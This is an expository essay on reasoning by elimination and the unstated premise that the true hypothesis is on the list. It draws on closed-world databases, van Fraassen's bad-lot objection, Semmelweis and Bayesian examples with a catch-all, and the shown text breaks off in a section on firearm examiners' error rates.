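# Conclusions by elimination and the hidden closed-world assumption in AI reasoning

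## What an argument by elimination takes for granted

An argument by elimination accepts one hypothesis because the reasoner has ruled out every other hypothesis on a list. Doctors argue this way when the tests for every other disease they had in mind come back negative, and so do mechanics and detectives. Language models do it too, when a user asks why a program keeps crashing or which of four exam answers is right. The method often works well, but it depends on the premise that the right hypothesis was on the list to begin with, which people seldom write down.

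Suppose a shop's website stops loading on a Monday morning. The engineer on duty thinks of three possible causes: the database has crashed, a faulty software update has gone out, or the network connection has failed. The database answers a test query. The update log shows no release since Thursday, and the site ran normally all weekend. The engineer blames the network and telephones the provider. Written out, the reasoning runs:

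1. The database crashed, or an update broke the site, or the network failed. (A or B or C)
2. The database did not crash. (Not A)
3. No update broke the site. (Not B)
4. So the network failed. (So C)

Logicians call this form disjunctive syllogism. It is deductively valid, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Suppose lines 2 and 3 are true and line 4 is false. Then the database did not crash, no update broke the site and the network did not fail. But line 1 is true only if at least one of the three happened, so line 1 must be false. An argument that excludes thirty-nine of forty candidates is valid for the same reason.

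The elimination also works if two of the causes could have occurred together, because "or" here allows for that. But the reverse inference, from "the network failed" to "so the database is fine", requires the further assumption that only one thing went wrong. An engineer who stops looking after finding one fault is making that assumption.

Since the form is valid, a wrong answer can only come from a false premise. Line 2 would be false if the test query had gone to a backup copy of the database while the main one was down. This is a false exclusion, which means ruling out a hypothesis that is true. Line 1 would be false if the site's security certificate had expired that Monday morning and nobody had considered that cause, in which case the engineer would have done every check correctly and still got the wrong answer.

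The two mistakes look the same to the engineer, who blames the network in both cases, but they need different remedies. A better test of the database would expose the false exclusion, whereas no database test would reveal an expired certificate.

### The premise about the list

The completeness premise is the claim, often unstated, that the list of hypotheses under consideration includes the true one. The list does not have to include every conceivable cause. If the network really had failed, the engineer's completeness premise would have been true despite the forgotten certificates, but only by luck, and the engineer would have had no good reason to believe it. Most of the difficulty with elimination comes from this difference between a list that happens to include the true hypothesis and a list that someone has good reason to trust.

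We can make the premise visible by adding a fourth option to line 1, "or something else". This is the catch-all hypothesis, that none of the named explanations is true. Line 1 can then hardly be false, since something took the site down. But the same two exclusions now show only that "the network failed, or something else happened". To conclude that the network failed, the engineer would also have to rule out "something else", which the original argument assumed without anyone having done it.

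Ruling out the catch-all is harder than ruling out a crashed database. The statisticians G. A. Barnard and Leonard Savage argued about the catch-all at a forum whose transcript is available as Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. Savage held that one can always complete a list by adding "something else". Barnard replied that nobody knows the probability that a penny lands heads given the hypothesis "something else". The engineer has the same problem. If the database has crashed, a test query should fail, so a successful query counts against a crash, but "something else" implies no definite result for that query or any other single test. The engineer can justify dropping it only by knowing how the list was made and what it covers.

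Many arguments that look like elimination are looser. If the engineer had written "no update since Thursday, so an update is an unlikely culprit", the argument would have made one candidate look worse than another without ruling any out. Accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its available rivals is inference to the best explanation, which philosophers also call abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook rule: given evidence E and candidate explanations H1 to Hn, infer the truth of the one that best explains E.

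In the encyclopedia's example, Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship. Someone sees them jogging together and naturally concludes that they have made up. The conclusion no longer looks safe when it emerges that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle. With a valid deduction, new information may persuade the engineer that a premise was false, but no extra premise can undo the conclusion while the original premises stand. Elimination therefore requires stronger evidence, because the rivals have to be false and not just inferior, but its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Both kinds of argument depend on the list of candidates. The textbook rule selects the best of H1 to Hn, but it doesn't ensure that the truth is one of them.

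### Closed and open worlds

Under what computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, anything a database neither records nor implies counts as false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. A user who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that flight 103 does not fly that route. Under the open-world assumption, anything not recorded or implied is unknown, so the user could not tell whether flight 103 flies that route.

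The closed-world rule is practical because each flight serves very few of the world's cities, and an airline could not feasibly record all the cities each flight doesn't serve. But Reiter acknowledged that leaving out these negative facts "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". Someone who did not know whether a given flight served a given city could not use the convention.

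The presumption is usually sound for a timetable. Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, describes a traveller whose timetable for the Belfast to Dublin train shows stops at Dundalk and Drogheda. When a friend asks whether the train stops at Newry, the traveller says no. Cummings presents this reasoning as a valid deduction: if the train stopped at Newry, the timetable would show it; the timetable does not show it; so the train does not stop there. The traveller is entitled to the first premise because timetables are complete, and to the second because the traveller has checked every stop. The argument would fail if the timetable were incomplete or the traveller had misread it.

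In a medical record, unlike a timetable, a blank space under "allergies" might mean either that the patient has none or that nobody asked. A doctor who assumes the patient has none could prescribe a drug that causes harm. HL7's *Empty Sections and Missing Data*, part of an international standard for patient summaries, distinguishes these cases. A system that leaves the allergy section without an entry must give a reason for the gap in the record, generally "unavailable" or "notasked". A separate code stands for "no known allergy", which is a finding about the patient.

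Most sources of information are complete about some things but not others. The University of Texas teaching page *Closed World Assumption* uses the example of checking whether a company has an employee over eighty. If the company's database lists no such person, there probably is none. We couldn't use the same database to draw conclusions about the ages of the company's customers. *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, by Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, starts from this situation, in which a source is complete about only part of its subject. The local closed-world assumption applies the closed-world rule only to the kinds of fact that someone has declared complete, and treats other missing facts as unknown.

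### How elimination closes the world

An argument by elimination treats explanations the way the airline database treats flights. The engineer's list is like a small database with three entries of the form "this could have caused the failure", none of which concerns certificates. On an open-world reading, the missing entry leaves it unsettled whether a certificate could be to blame. A closed-world reading makes that explanation false, along with every other explanation the engineer did not think of. The closed-world reading and the modest assumption that the failure had some explanation together imply line 1 of the argument, that the cause was the database, an update or the network.

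The completeness premise amounts to a closed-world assumption about the possible explanations of one event. The engineer need not claim to know everything about computers, only everything that could have taken this site down this morning, which is still a lot to know. This differs from the database case in two ways. A database designer normally adopts the closed-world rule on purpose, but someone arguing by elimination may adopt it without noticing. Also, when a flight is missing from a database, the conclusion is negative (there is no such flight), whereas elimination uses a set of negatives to reach a positive conclusion. The engineer concludes that the network failed, and someone at the provider starts looking for a fault that may not exist.

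Researchers in artificial intelligence have written this step down as an explicit rule. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) uses what he calls explanation closure axioms. For example, one axiom is that if a wall has changed colour, someone painted or wallpapered it. "Closure" means that these alternatives are exhaustive. Schubert mainly uses such axioms to infer that things have stayed the same. If nobody painted or wallpapered the wall, it is still the old colour. But the axiom also supports elimination, because if the wall has changed colour and nobody wallpapered it, someone painted it.

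Schubert acknowledges the usual complaint about these axioms, that they fail as soon as the imagined world gets richer. People also spray, tile and panel walls, and walls decay. He replies that ordinary rules about effects are no more reliable. "Someone with paint and a brush can paint the wall" fails once the paint has dried out, yet researchers rely on rules like that without apology. This is a fair defence of using closure axioms in a model, but it doesn't make the list of causes any more complete for a real house.

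*Abduction Vs. Closure In Causal Theories* (Konolige, 1992) compares two ways of getting from observations to explanations. Abduction looks for hypotheses that would account for what was seen. The closure method adds closure axioms to the causal theory and then deduces the explanation. Konolige finds that the closure method is strictly stronger, but that it "requires full knowledge of causation in a domain". An engineer who moves from "the network is my best guess" to "it must be the network" has, in effect, claimed to have that knowledge.

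### When the list is secure

Sometimes people have a complete list of the possibilities, or one close enough, and then elimination works as well as any other argument. In the board game Cluedo, the rules make one of six characters the murderer, so a player who has seen the cards for five of them in other players' hands knows that the sixth did it.

In mathematics, a list of possibilities can be complete by definition. For example, every whole number is either even or odd, so to prove that n is even whenever n² is even, it is enough to rule out that n is odd. If n were odd, it would equal 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and n² would equal 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd. That contradicts the assumption that n² is even, so n is even.

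If one of five keys opens a door and four of them do not, the fifth does. The completeness premise, that one of the five opens the door, rests on memory or on the word of whoever handed over the keys, and it is false if the landlord has changed the lock. The right key can also be wrongly excluded if someone tries it upside down.

In each of these cases, we know the list is complete from a rule, a definition or an inventory, not from the elimination itself. Schubert makes a similar point about knowing which actions have taken place in a situation. A person who was in the room the whole time can often be sure of having seen everything relevant. A reader can rely on a storyteller to mention it if Joe unloaded the gun before pulling the trigger. Someone carrying out a plan can keep other people from interfering. Schubert allows that a prankster hiding in the closet could have repainted the wall,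 so the certainty is practical rather than absolute, and it applies to a particular place and time.

Other lists only look closed. Savage's example, in the exchange with Barnard, was the question "What is the melting point of californium?" The question assumes that californium melts at a particular temperature, so even a list of every possible temperature, which seems complete, could leave out the truth. Californium might pass straight from solid to gas, or soften gradually as glass does, and then no temperature on the list would be right.

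Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prediction rested on Newton's theory of gravitation and the assumption that there were no planets beyond the seven already known. Anyone who treated that list of planets as complete and trusted the observations would have had to conclude by elimination that Newton's theory was wrong. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each rejected the assumption about the planets instead and proposed an eighth, Neptune, which astronomers found not long afterwards.

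### From the list to the verdict

McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, follows earlier philosophers in dividing the method into two steps, listing the possibilities and then using evidence to eliminate them. McCoy thinks the first step poses the serious philosophical problem. He notes that Sherlock Holmes's maxim, that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth, holds only if the truth was among the possibilities at the start. He leaves the practical difficulties of the second step to scientists. That division of labour makes sense for theories of gravity, but when someone is diagnosing a problem with a website or a patient, a bad test can do as much damage as an incomplete list of possibilities.

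Besides listing candidates and ruling some out, people and machines with limited time must decide when to stop and what to accept. The engineer listed three causes, ruled out two, and stopped almost without deciding to, because having one candidate left felt like the end of the job. Settling on a conclusion before considering reasonable alternatives or gathering enough information is called premature closure. The engineer might have avoided it by considering a fourth cause or spending ten more minutes reading the server's error messages.

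Accepting the last remaining candidate is a separate step, because ruling out the others doesn't require anyone to believe it. The engineer could have tested the network directly before blaming it. If that wasn't possible, the engineer could have abstained, which means declining to choose when no available answer has support. The term usually describes automated systems, but people can abstain too. From a note reading "cause unknown, database and updates checked", the next shift would have known what had been ruled out and could still have looked for other causes, including the certificate.

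## What could justify believing that the truth is on the list

The engineer who blames the network needs a reason to think the list of three causes was complete, and testing those causes more carefully will not provide one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this difficulty into a general objection to inference to the best explanation in his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. The objection applies equally to elimination, since both methods draw their conclusion from a list somebody has made.

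### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can compare only the hypotheses that someone has thought of.
2. The comparison shows, at most, that one of them is better than the others.
3. To believe a hypothesis is to think it more likely to be true than false.
4. The best hypothesis on a list may still be improbable, because every hypothesis on the list may be false.
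5. So to believe the best one, we must already think that the truth is probably on the list.

If one item on the list is more likely than not to be true, the list is at least as likely to include the truth. Comparing the items can't justify the belief that the list includes the truth, because the comparison covers only what is on the list. *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality* (Shaffer, 2021) quotes van Fraassen as writing that inference to the best explanation "cannot supply the initial context of belief or opinion" in which it applies.

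In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén adapts an example of van Fraassen's to show how this can go wrong. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and some cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but nobody should believe it. Elimination would do no better. A medical examination could rule out the hallucination, and biology rules out the living cheese, which leaves only the prank because the person never considered a mouse.

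Philosophers disagree about how strong van Fraassen's claim is. Shaffer reads him as arguing that the truth is always more likely to lie among the hypotheses nobody has considered, because logic allows an enormous number of explanations for any data. Park, in *The Contextual Theory of Explanation and Inference to the Best Explanation*, reads him as saying only that such rivals might exist. The five steps above need only Park's weaker reading. They show that anyone who believes the truth is on the list has to justify that belief, but they don't show that justifying it is impossible.

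### Rivals that nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* gives a historical reason to expect this justification to be hard. Scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory after rejecting the alternatives they could think of. They had missed others that also fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, traces this argument to the older pessimistic induction, which concludes that current theories are probably false because so many successful past theories were. Magnus thinks Stanford's version is richer because it also offers an explanation of why science falls short.

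The history of theories of gravity shows how a list can look complete when few people have tried to extend it. McCoy recounts that the philosophers Jon Dorling and John Norton describe Einstein as reaching general relativity largely by elimination. Einstein considered equations relating the curvature of space and time to matter and energy. Only one set met the requirements that the equations take the same form in every coordinate system, agree with Newton's theory where that theory worked, and conserve energy and momentum.

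For decades afterwards, few physicists looked for other theories of gravity, and general relativity became the default. When they began to look seriously, they found what the philosopher John Earman calls a "zoo" of alternatives. Earman concludes that earlier physicists had no rational basis for giving Einstein's theory a high probability. The case differs from Stanford's pattern in that general relativity survived the later tests and the newly discovered rivals did not, so the early physicists did have the right theory on their list.

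In *Realism and the absence of rivals*, Dellsén replies to Stanford that the chance of a theory having an unnoticed rival depends on social and historical factors, such as how the scientific community is structured. On that view, the neglect of alternatives in early gravitational physics is weak evidence that scientists have missed alternatives in a large field whose members compete to overturn the accepted theory.

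### Can the objection be dismissed?

Peter Lipton, who wrote the standard book on inference to the best explanation, tried to avoid the problem by comparing a hypothesis with its own negation. Either someone broke into the house or nobody did, so a list of those two must include the truth. Dellsén applies this comparison to a house with a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Nobody broke in" is again a catch-all, this time for a list with one item, and it doesn't explain any of those facts. If a hypothesis only has to explain more than its negation does, then any hypothesis that would explain the mess wins, including one about a vengeful ghost.

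Lipton anticipated this difficulty and suggested an indirect comparison. If we can rank a more specific hypothesis, such as a break-in at three o'clock, above "nobody broke in", then "somebody broke in" must also rank above it, because a break-in at three o'clock is still a break-in. Dellsén points out that this comparison is no easier than the original, because "nobody broke in" still explains nothing and must now be compared with a claim that also specifies the time.

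Lipton's other argument starts from a premise van Fraassen seems to allow, that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. False background beliefs would skew the rankings, so scientists who rank well must have background beliefs that are mostly true or nearly so. Those beliefs came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking theories, so Lipton concludes that scientists must also be good at getting the truth onto their lists.

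Dellsén distinguishes two meanings of "good at ranking". It may mean ranking theories by the evidence, which scientists can do even when the evidence is misleading. Geologists did this when they preferred fixed continents to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, since the evidence favoured fixed continents until the 1950s or 1960s. Or it may mean ranking the theory closer to the truth first, regardless of the evidence, which nobody can do. Lipton needs the first meaning to make his starting point plausible and the second to reach his conclusion. Even if his argument worked, it would be an argument for the completeness premise, so Lipton accepts that the inference needs such a premise.

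Jonah Schupbach questions whether the objection is about inference at all. Any form of inference can give bad results from bad inputs. We don't blame deductive logic when someone reasons from false premises, so we shouldn't blame inference to the best explanation when someone starts from a poor list. Dellsén replies that a valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whereas the cheese example leads from true premises to an improbable one. The noises were real, and the prank was the best of the three explanations.

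Schupbach could answer that we should assume one of the listed hypotheses is true when we judge a form of inference. Dellsén shows that this standard would approve a terrible argument by elimination. Suppose a source has proposed ten hypotheses, nine of them have turned out false, and we conclude that the tenth is true. If we assume that one of the ten is true, the conclusion follows. Without that assumption, we would be trusting the source's tenth hypothesis because its other nine were false.

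Schupbach is right that when the engineer's list omits the truth, the argument has a false premise, not faulty logic. But the engineer still has to defend the premise that the truth is on the list.

Shaffer instead accuses van Fraassen of mixing up two standards of rationality. An ideally rational person would know every logically possible explanation, but an ordinary rational person knows only those that people have formulated and does nothing wrong by accepting the best of them. Shaffer grants that such conclusions are provisional and may not be the objectively most likely hypotheses.

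That concession gives up much of what was in dispute. Davey replies in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* that Shaffer has justified taking the best available theory seriously, but not believing it. In the early nineteenth century, the physicist David Brewster admired Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light but did not fully endorse it, partly because it had trouble explaining how gold, potassium and other substances interacted with light. Dellsén also favours a weaker conclusion, that we should adopt the best available explanation as a working hypothesis. On that view, the engineer could telephone the network provider without assuming the list was complete, as long as the case stayed open.

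### Knowing what further inquiry would find

Davey wants to keep the stronger conclusion, that the best explanation is true, and so adds conditions to the rule. The first is meant to rule out carelessness. A person on bad terms with one roommate finds a mess in the kitchen and blames that roommate, too angry to think of the other one. The blame is unjustified even though no other explanation has come to mind. Davey therefore requires a justified belief that the hypothesis is the best of all the *easily available* explanations, including any the person would have found by calming down, checking a textbook or asking a friend with the right knowledge.

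Being careful isn't always enough. In another of Davey's examples, someone searches a large forest for Bigfoot day and night, in different seasons, leaves hidden cameras, and finds nothing. "There is no Bigfoot here" is now the best explanation available to anyone. But neither the searcher nor the experts know much about the forest. It might extend much further than anyone thought, or be full of animals that are unusually good at hiding. Davey's second condition is a justified belief that the hypothesis would remain the best even if inquiry continued freely and people thought of new explanations.

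The second condition covers rivals that nobody has conceived, so it is at least as demanding as van Fraassen's requirement. Davey acknowledges the resulting worry that evidence strong enough to satisfy the condition might support the hypothesis directly, which would make the inference to the best explanation redundant. Davey also accepts the odd consequence that if an asteroid destroyed the forest, it would become easier to justify believing that Bigfoot had not lived there, because no one could discover anything more in it. That may be a reasonable rule for when to stop inquiring, but the forest's destruction is not evidence about what was in it.

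To show how someone could meet the second condition, Davey cites the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests, which a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Mayo observes that a detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall without examining each one. The physicist Jean Perrin reasoned similarly about Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. He argued that any cause outside the liquid would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. The experiments showed only uncoordinated motion, which ruled out all external causes, including those nobody had thought of.

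### Semmelweis and Holmesian inference

Some philosophers think that elimination can produce knowledge without any ranking of explanations. Bird, in *Eliminative Abduction*, calls the method "Holmesian inference", after Sherlock Holmes, and gives it three premises:

- **Determinism:** the fact in question has an explanation.
- **Selection:** the hypotheses on the list are the only ones that could explain it.
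- **Falsification:** the evidence has shown all but one of them to be false.

It follows that the remaining hypothesis is the explanation. Selection is the premise that the list is complete, and Bird makes it easier to satisfy by reading "could" narrowly. Just before the 2008 American election, it was true that John McCain or Barack Obama could win and that Ralph Nader could not, although a Nader victory was logically possible. Similarly, the list can be complete even if it leaves out explanations that would be true only in circumstances very different from the actual ones.

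Bird relies here on externalism, the view that whether people know something can depend on facts they cannot check. McCoy objects that Bird defends the general idea that we can know things by inference but does not show that we know this particular premise. The engineer's case shows why that matters in practice. An expired certificate is not a remote possibility, but an engineer who has forgotten about certificates has no way of noticing that the list leaves it out.

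Bird's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who became an assistant in one of the two maternity wards of the Vienna General Hospital in 1846. Medical students worked in the first ward and midwives in the second. Between 1841 and 1846 the mortality rate was 9.92% in the first ward and 3.88% in the second, mainly because of childbed fever. Semmelweis wanted to know why the first ward's rate was so much higher.

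Overcrowding could not explain the difference, because the second ward was more crowded. The climate and an epidemic in the city could not explain it either, because they affected both wards. Injuries from the students' rough examinations seemed trivial next to those of childbirth itself. Some people suspected that the priest frightened women when he walked through the ward to reach the dying, so Semmelweis had him take another route, but the death rate did not fall. Women in the first ward gave birth on their backs, so Semmelweis had them lie on their sides, which also had no effect.

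In 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died from an autopsy wound with the same symptoms as the women. This drew Semmelweis's attention to another difference between the wards. The students came to the maternity ward from dissecting corpses, and the midwives did not. Semmelweis made the students wash their hands in chlorinated water. From 1847 to 1858 the mortality rates were 3.57% in the first ward and 3.05% in the second.

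Bird admits that rejecting the earlier explanations did not by itself give Semmelweis knowledge. Doctors of the time had proposed other causes, and Semmelweis could not know that the list was complete. The eliminations made infection from the students' hands likely enough to be worth testing. According to Bird, the knowledge came from the hand-washing, through what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference, which holds that if two situations differ in only one relevant respect, that respect must be responsible for any difference in the outcome.

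The second ward strengthens the test. Its mortality fell by 0.83 percentage points between the two periods, while the first ward's fell by 6.35. A change in the weather or in the health of Vienna's mothers should have affected both wards, so the serious rival explanations were other things that changed only in the first ward at about the same time. Semmelweis still had to assume that there were no such changes, but that is much easier to check than whether a list includes every possible cause of childbed fever.

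The test also supported a more modest conclusion than the one Semmelweis drew, namely that the students' hands carried something harmful that washing removed. Semmelweis insisted that this was matter from corpses or other decaying tissue, and that it caused every case of the disease. When women fell ill without contact with the students, he blamed decay inside their own bodies, but this could not explain why only about 0.5% died after giving birth at home. Bird regards the claim about hands as established and the claim about corpses as false.

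The search for the cause of AIDS followed a similar course. In the early 1980s researchers suspected recreational drugs, a bacterium, a virus, or an immune system overloaded by common infections. Then haemophiliacs and people who had received blood transfusions, including a baby, developed the disease. That ruled out explanations based on drugs or sexual habits. The clotting product that haemophiliacs used had passed through filters that remove bacteria, fungi and parasites, so a virus was the only candidate left.

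But prions, infectious proteins small enough to pass through such filters, were only just becoming a subject of research, and Bird notes that AIDS researchers would not have considered them. The eliminations therefore made a viral cause very probable but did not prove it. Luc Montagnier settled the question in 1983 by isolating the virus now called HIV. In both of Bird's cases, investigators used elimination to decide where to look, then confirmed the surviving hypothesis with a direct test.

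### Inference to the only explanation

Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, argues that scientists should aim for inference to the only explanation, which means collecting evidence until it rules out every competing explanation but one. Woodward denies that the quality of an explanation is normally a sign of its truth. Predicting schizophrenia from a handful of genes would be very useful, but its usefulness is no evidence that anyone can do it. In fact, the genetic influence comes from a very large number of genes with small effects. Similarly, a theory that would explain a great deal if true is worth investigating, but the reasons for believing it have to come from the investigation.

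Woodward agrees with Stanford that unconsidered alternatives weaken the support for a theory, but thinks scientists can often exclude many of them at once. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives a treatment. If the treated patients do better, the experimenter can conclude that background factors are very unlikely to have caused both the treatment and the recovery, without naming those factors.

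Physicists have done something comparable for gravity. The parameterised post-Newtonian formalism describes a space of gravitational theories using a small set of measurable quantities and principles. One of these is the equivalence principle, which implies that objects of different materials fall in the same way. An experiment that confirms it rules out every theory that violates it, including those that nobody has written down. Woodward reports that repeating this procedure with other tests leaves only general relativity.

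This answers Stanford better than an assurance that physicists have thought hard, because it organises the rival theories into a space that physicists can search. But it still needs a completeness premise. Earman proposed a similar programme, and McCoy objects that any such classification begins by assuming what a theory of gravity must be like, for instance that it must be geometrical. That assumption also needs justification. Woodward limits the risk by claiming only that a theory is correct to a good approximation within a certain range. Newton's theory, for example, has no known rival that fits the evidence where gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light.

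### When a search finds no rivals

McCoy thinks the missing justification can come from evidence about the research itself. If children have searched a garden thoroughly for Easter eggs and can't find any more, there are probably few left. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) gives a mathematical version of this reasoning for scientific theories. A long, unsuccessful search for alternatives suggests that few exist, and if few exist, scientists are more likely to have found the right theory.

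They count a theory as right if it is consistent with all past and future observations, which philosophers call being empirically adequate. They avoid talking about truth because anyone can invent endless theories that make identical predictions, for instance by adding a meaningless variable. Their model considers two theories alternatives only if they make different predictions and solve the problem in different ways, so changing the value of one number does not create a new theory.

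Let T stand for "the theory is empirically adequate" and F for "scientists have not found an alternative". The proof that F raises the probability of T uses these conditions:

- F affects the probability of T only through what it suggests about the number of alternatives. If we already knew that number, F would tell us nothing more about T.
- The difficulty of the search, which includes the scientists' abilities and resources, is independent of the number of alternatives.
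- Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder search never makes failure less likely.
- Having more alternatives never makes T more likely.
- There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives, both with some probability, such that the smaller makes T more likely and, for at least one level of difficulty, also makes F more likely.

Under these conditions P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search counts in favour of the theory. A second theorem extends the result to people who suspect there are infinitely many alternatives but aren't certain of it.

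The theorem doesn't give the size of the increase, and a search can also fail because the searchers are not good enough. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or three. Its chance of being adequate is 80% if it has none and 20% if it has three, so 50% overall. The searchers are equally likely to be strong or weak. If there are three alternatives, strong searchers miss them all 10% of the time and weak searchers 90% of the time. If there are no alternatives, neither strong nor weak searchers find any.

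The chance of finding nothing is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After a failed search, the probability that there are no alternatives is 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds, and the probability that the theory is adequate is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6. The failure raises the theory's chances from 50% to 60%, but it also raises the probability that the searchers are weak from 50% to about 63%. The same failure would have raised the theory's chances to about 75% if we had known from the start that the searchers were strong, but to only 52% if we had known they were weak.

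Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search for alternatives may do more to show that the problem is too hard for current science than to support the theory. *Inferring the unconfirmed*, a later summary for general readers by Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, adds that the increase in the theory's probability may be tiny. Their model counts the searchers' abilities as part of the difficulty of the search, but each scientist must judge how likely each level of difficulty is. Evidence for that judgement has to come from elsewhere, such as the searchers' record of finding alternatives when they existed.

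Other critics question the conditions themselves. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, asks why a theory should become less probable when it has more rivals. Scientists don't choose theories at random, so the number of rivals alone should not determine a theory's probability. Van Basshuysen also gives an example with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which support the same background theory. When one of those five drops out, the background theory becomes less likely, and van Basshuysen calculates that the probability of each of the other four falls from 10% to about 9.9%.

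This calculation counts the same loss twice. Ordinary probability gives each of the nine remaining hypotheses one ninth, or about 11%, which already reflects the background theory's fall from one half to four ninths. The more general complaint is still sound, because an experiment that refutes a rival may also count against the theory we are interested in. It therefore matters why the rivals were eliminated as well as how many remain.

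Tushar Menon has argued that the failed search makes a significant difference only to people whose initial beliefs about the number of alternatives are implausible and specially adjusted. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the beliefs required are reasonable in a successful field of research.

The argument would have been weak for general relativity in its early decades, because the lack of known rivals mostly reflected how little anyone had searched. It was stronger for the Higgs particle. From the mid-1980s physicists were fairly sure that the particle existed, because they could find no other way to make their theory consistent, and experiments at CERN eventually detected it. Dawid and colleagues note that physicists were confident only in the general mechanism. They had several detailed models of how it might work and did not particularly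 trust any of them.

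## How much the last remaining hypothesis is worth

Suppose the engineer admits that the list may be incomplete and puts the chance of a cause nobody has thought of at 10%. The engineer can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to work out how confident to be in the network explanation after ruling out the database and the update.

### Bayes' rule with a catch-all

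The formula needs two numbers for each hypothesis. The prior is its probability before the evidence comes in, and the likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Let H1 to Hn be the named hypotheses, H0 the catch-all and E the evidence, and assume that exactly one hypothesis is true. Then for each of them:

P(Hi | E) = P(Hi) × P(E | Hi) / S

Here S is the sum of P(Hj) × P(E | Hj) over all the hypotheses, including H0. We call this product, the prior of a hypothesis times its likelihood, the weight of the hypothesis. Dividing each weight by S makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

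Say the engineer gives the database, the update and the network 30% each, and "something else" 10%. A perfect test then clears the database, so its probability falls to zero. If the other three hypotheses make that test result equally likely, Bayes' rule divides each of their priors by the remaining 0.7. The network rises from 30% to about 43%, and "something else" rises from 10% to about 14%. Clearing the update as well raises them to 75% and 25%.

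The network was three times as probable as "something else" at the start, and it still is after the other listed causes are ruled out. Ruling out a listed cause raises the probability of both by the same factor, unless the evidence is more likely under one than the other. So the engineer should become more confident that the network failed, and also more confident that the true cause isn't on the list.

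When perfect tests have ruled out every named rival, the remaining hypothesis has probability s / (s + c), where s is its prior and c is the prior of the catch-all. If c is zero, this is 100% however small s was, so a cause that began with one chance in a million would become certain. This is Holmes's "however improbable" taken literally. If 1% were set aside for the catch-all, the same cause would end up with about one chance in ten thousand.

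### Three guns and an unknown one

Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose the police find a cartridge case at a shooting and later seize three guns. They think there is a 0.3 chance for each gun that it fired the cartridge, and a 0.1 chance that a gun they haven't found did. A firearm examiner compares the cartridge case with cases fired from the first two guns and excludes both, but nobody has tested the third.

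The examiner wrongly excludes the true source 5% of the time and correctly excludes a non-source 90% of the time. We also assume that, given which gun is the source, one comparison has no effect on the other. The calculation is then:

| True source | Prior | Chance of excluding gun 1 | Chance of excluding gun 2 | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0135 | 3.8% |
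| Gun 2 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0135 | 3.8% |
| Gun 3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.2430 | 69.2% |
| Unknown gun | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0810 | 23.1% |

The weights add up to 0.351, so the probability that it was the third gun is 0.243 / 0.351, or about 69%. A detective who concludes that it was the third gun has about a 31% chance of being wrong. The unknown gun accounts for about 23 percentage points of that risk, and the two excluded guns together account for the other 8.

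Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Change to the example | Third gun | Unknown gun | Two excluded guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Examiner never excludes the true source | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Examiner excludes the true source 10% of the time | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| Examiner excludes a non-source only 50% of the time | 65% | 22% | 13% |
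| No unknown gun; one third for each named gun | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.25 for each named gun and for the unknown gun | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.4 for the unknown gun; 0.2 for each named gun | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 0.1 for the third gun; 0.4 for each of the first two | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Within these ranges, the priors matter much more than the examiner's accuracy. Better comparisons of the first two guns cannot raise the third gun's probability above 75%, because they don't distinguish it from the unknown gun. The third gun's own prior matters too. In the last row, it is unlikely to begin with, and excluding the two likelier guns leaves it no more probable than the unknown gun.

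### How often examiners exclude the right gun

The 5% in the example is higher than the rates researchers have measured for firearms. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues had 228 American examiners make 1,811 comparisons. Examiners could answer "identification" (same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". They wrongly eliminated the true source once, a rate of about 0.1%. But when the guns were different, they answered "elimination" 63.5% of the time and "inconclusive" 35.9% of the time.

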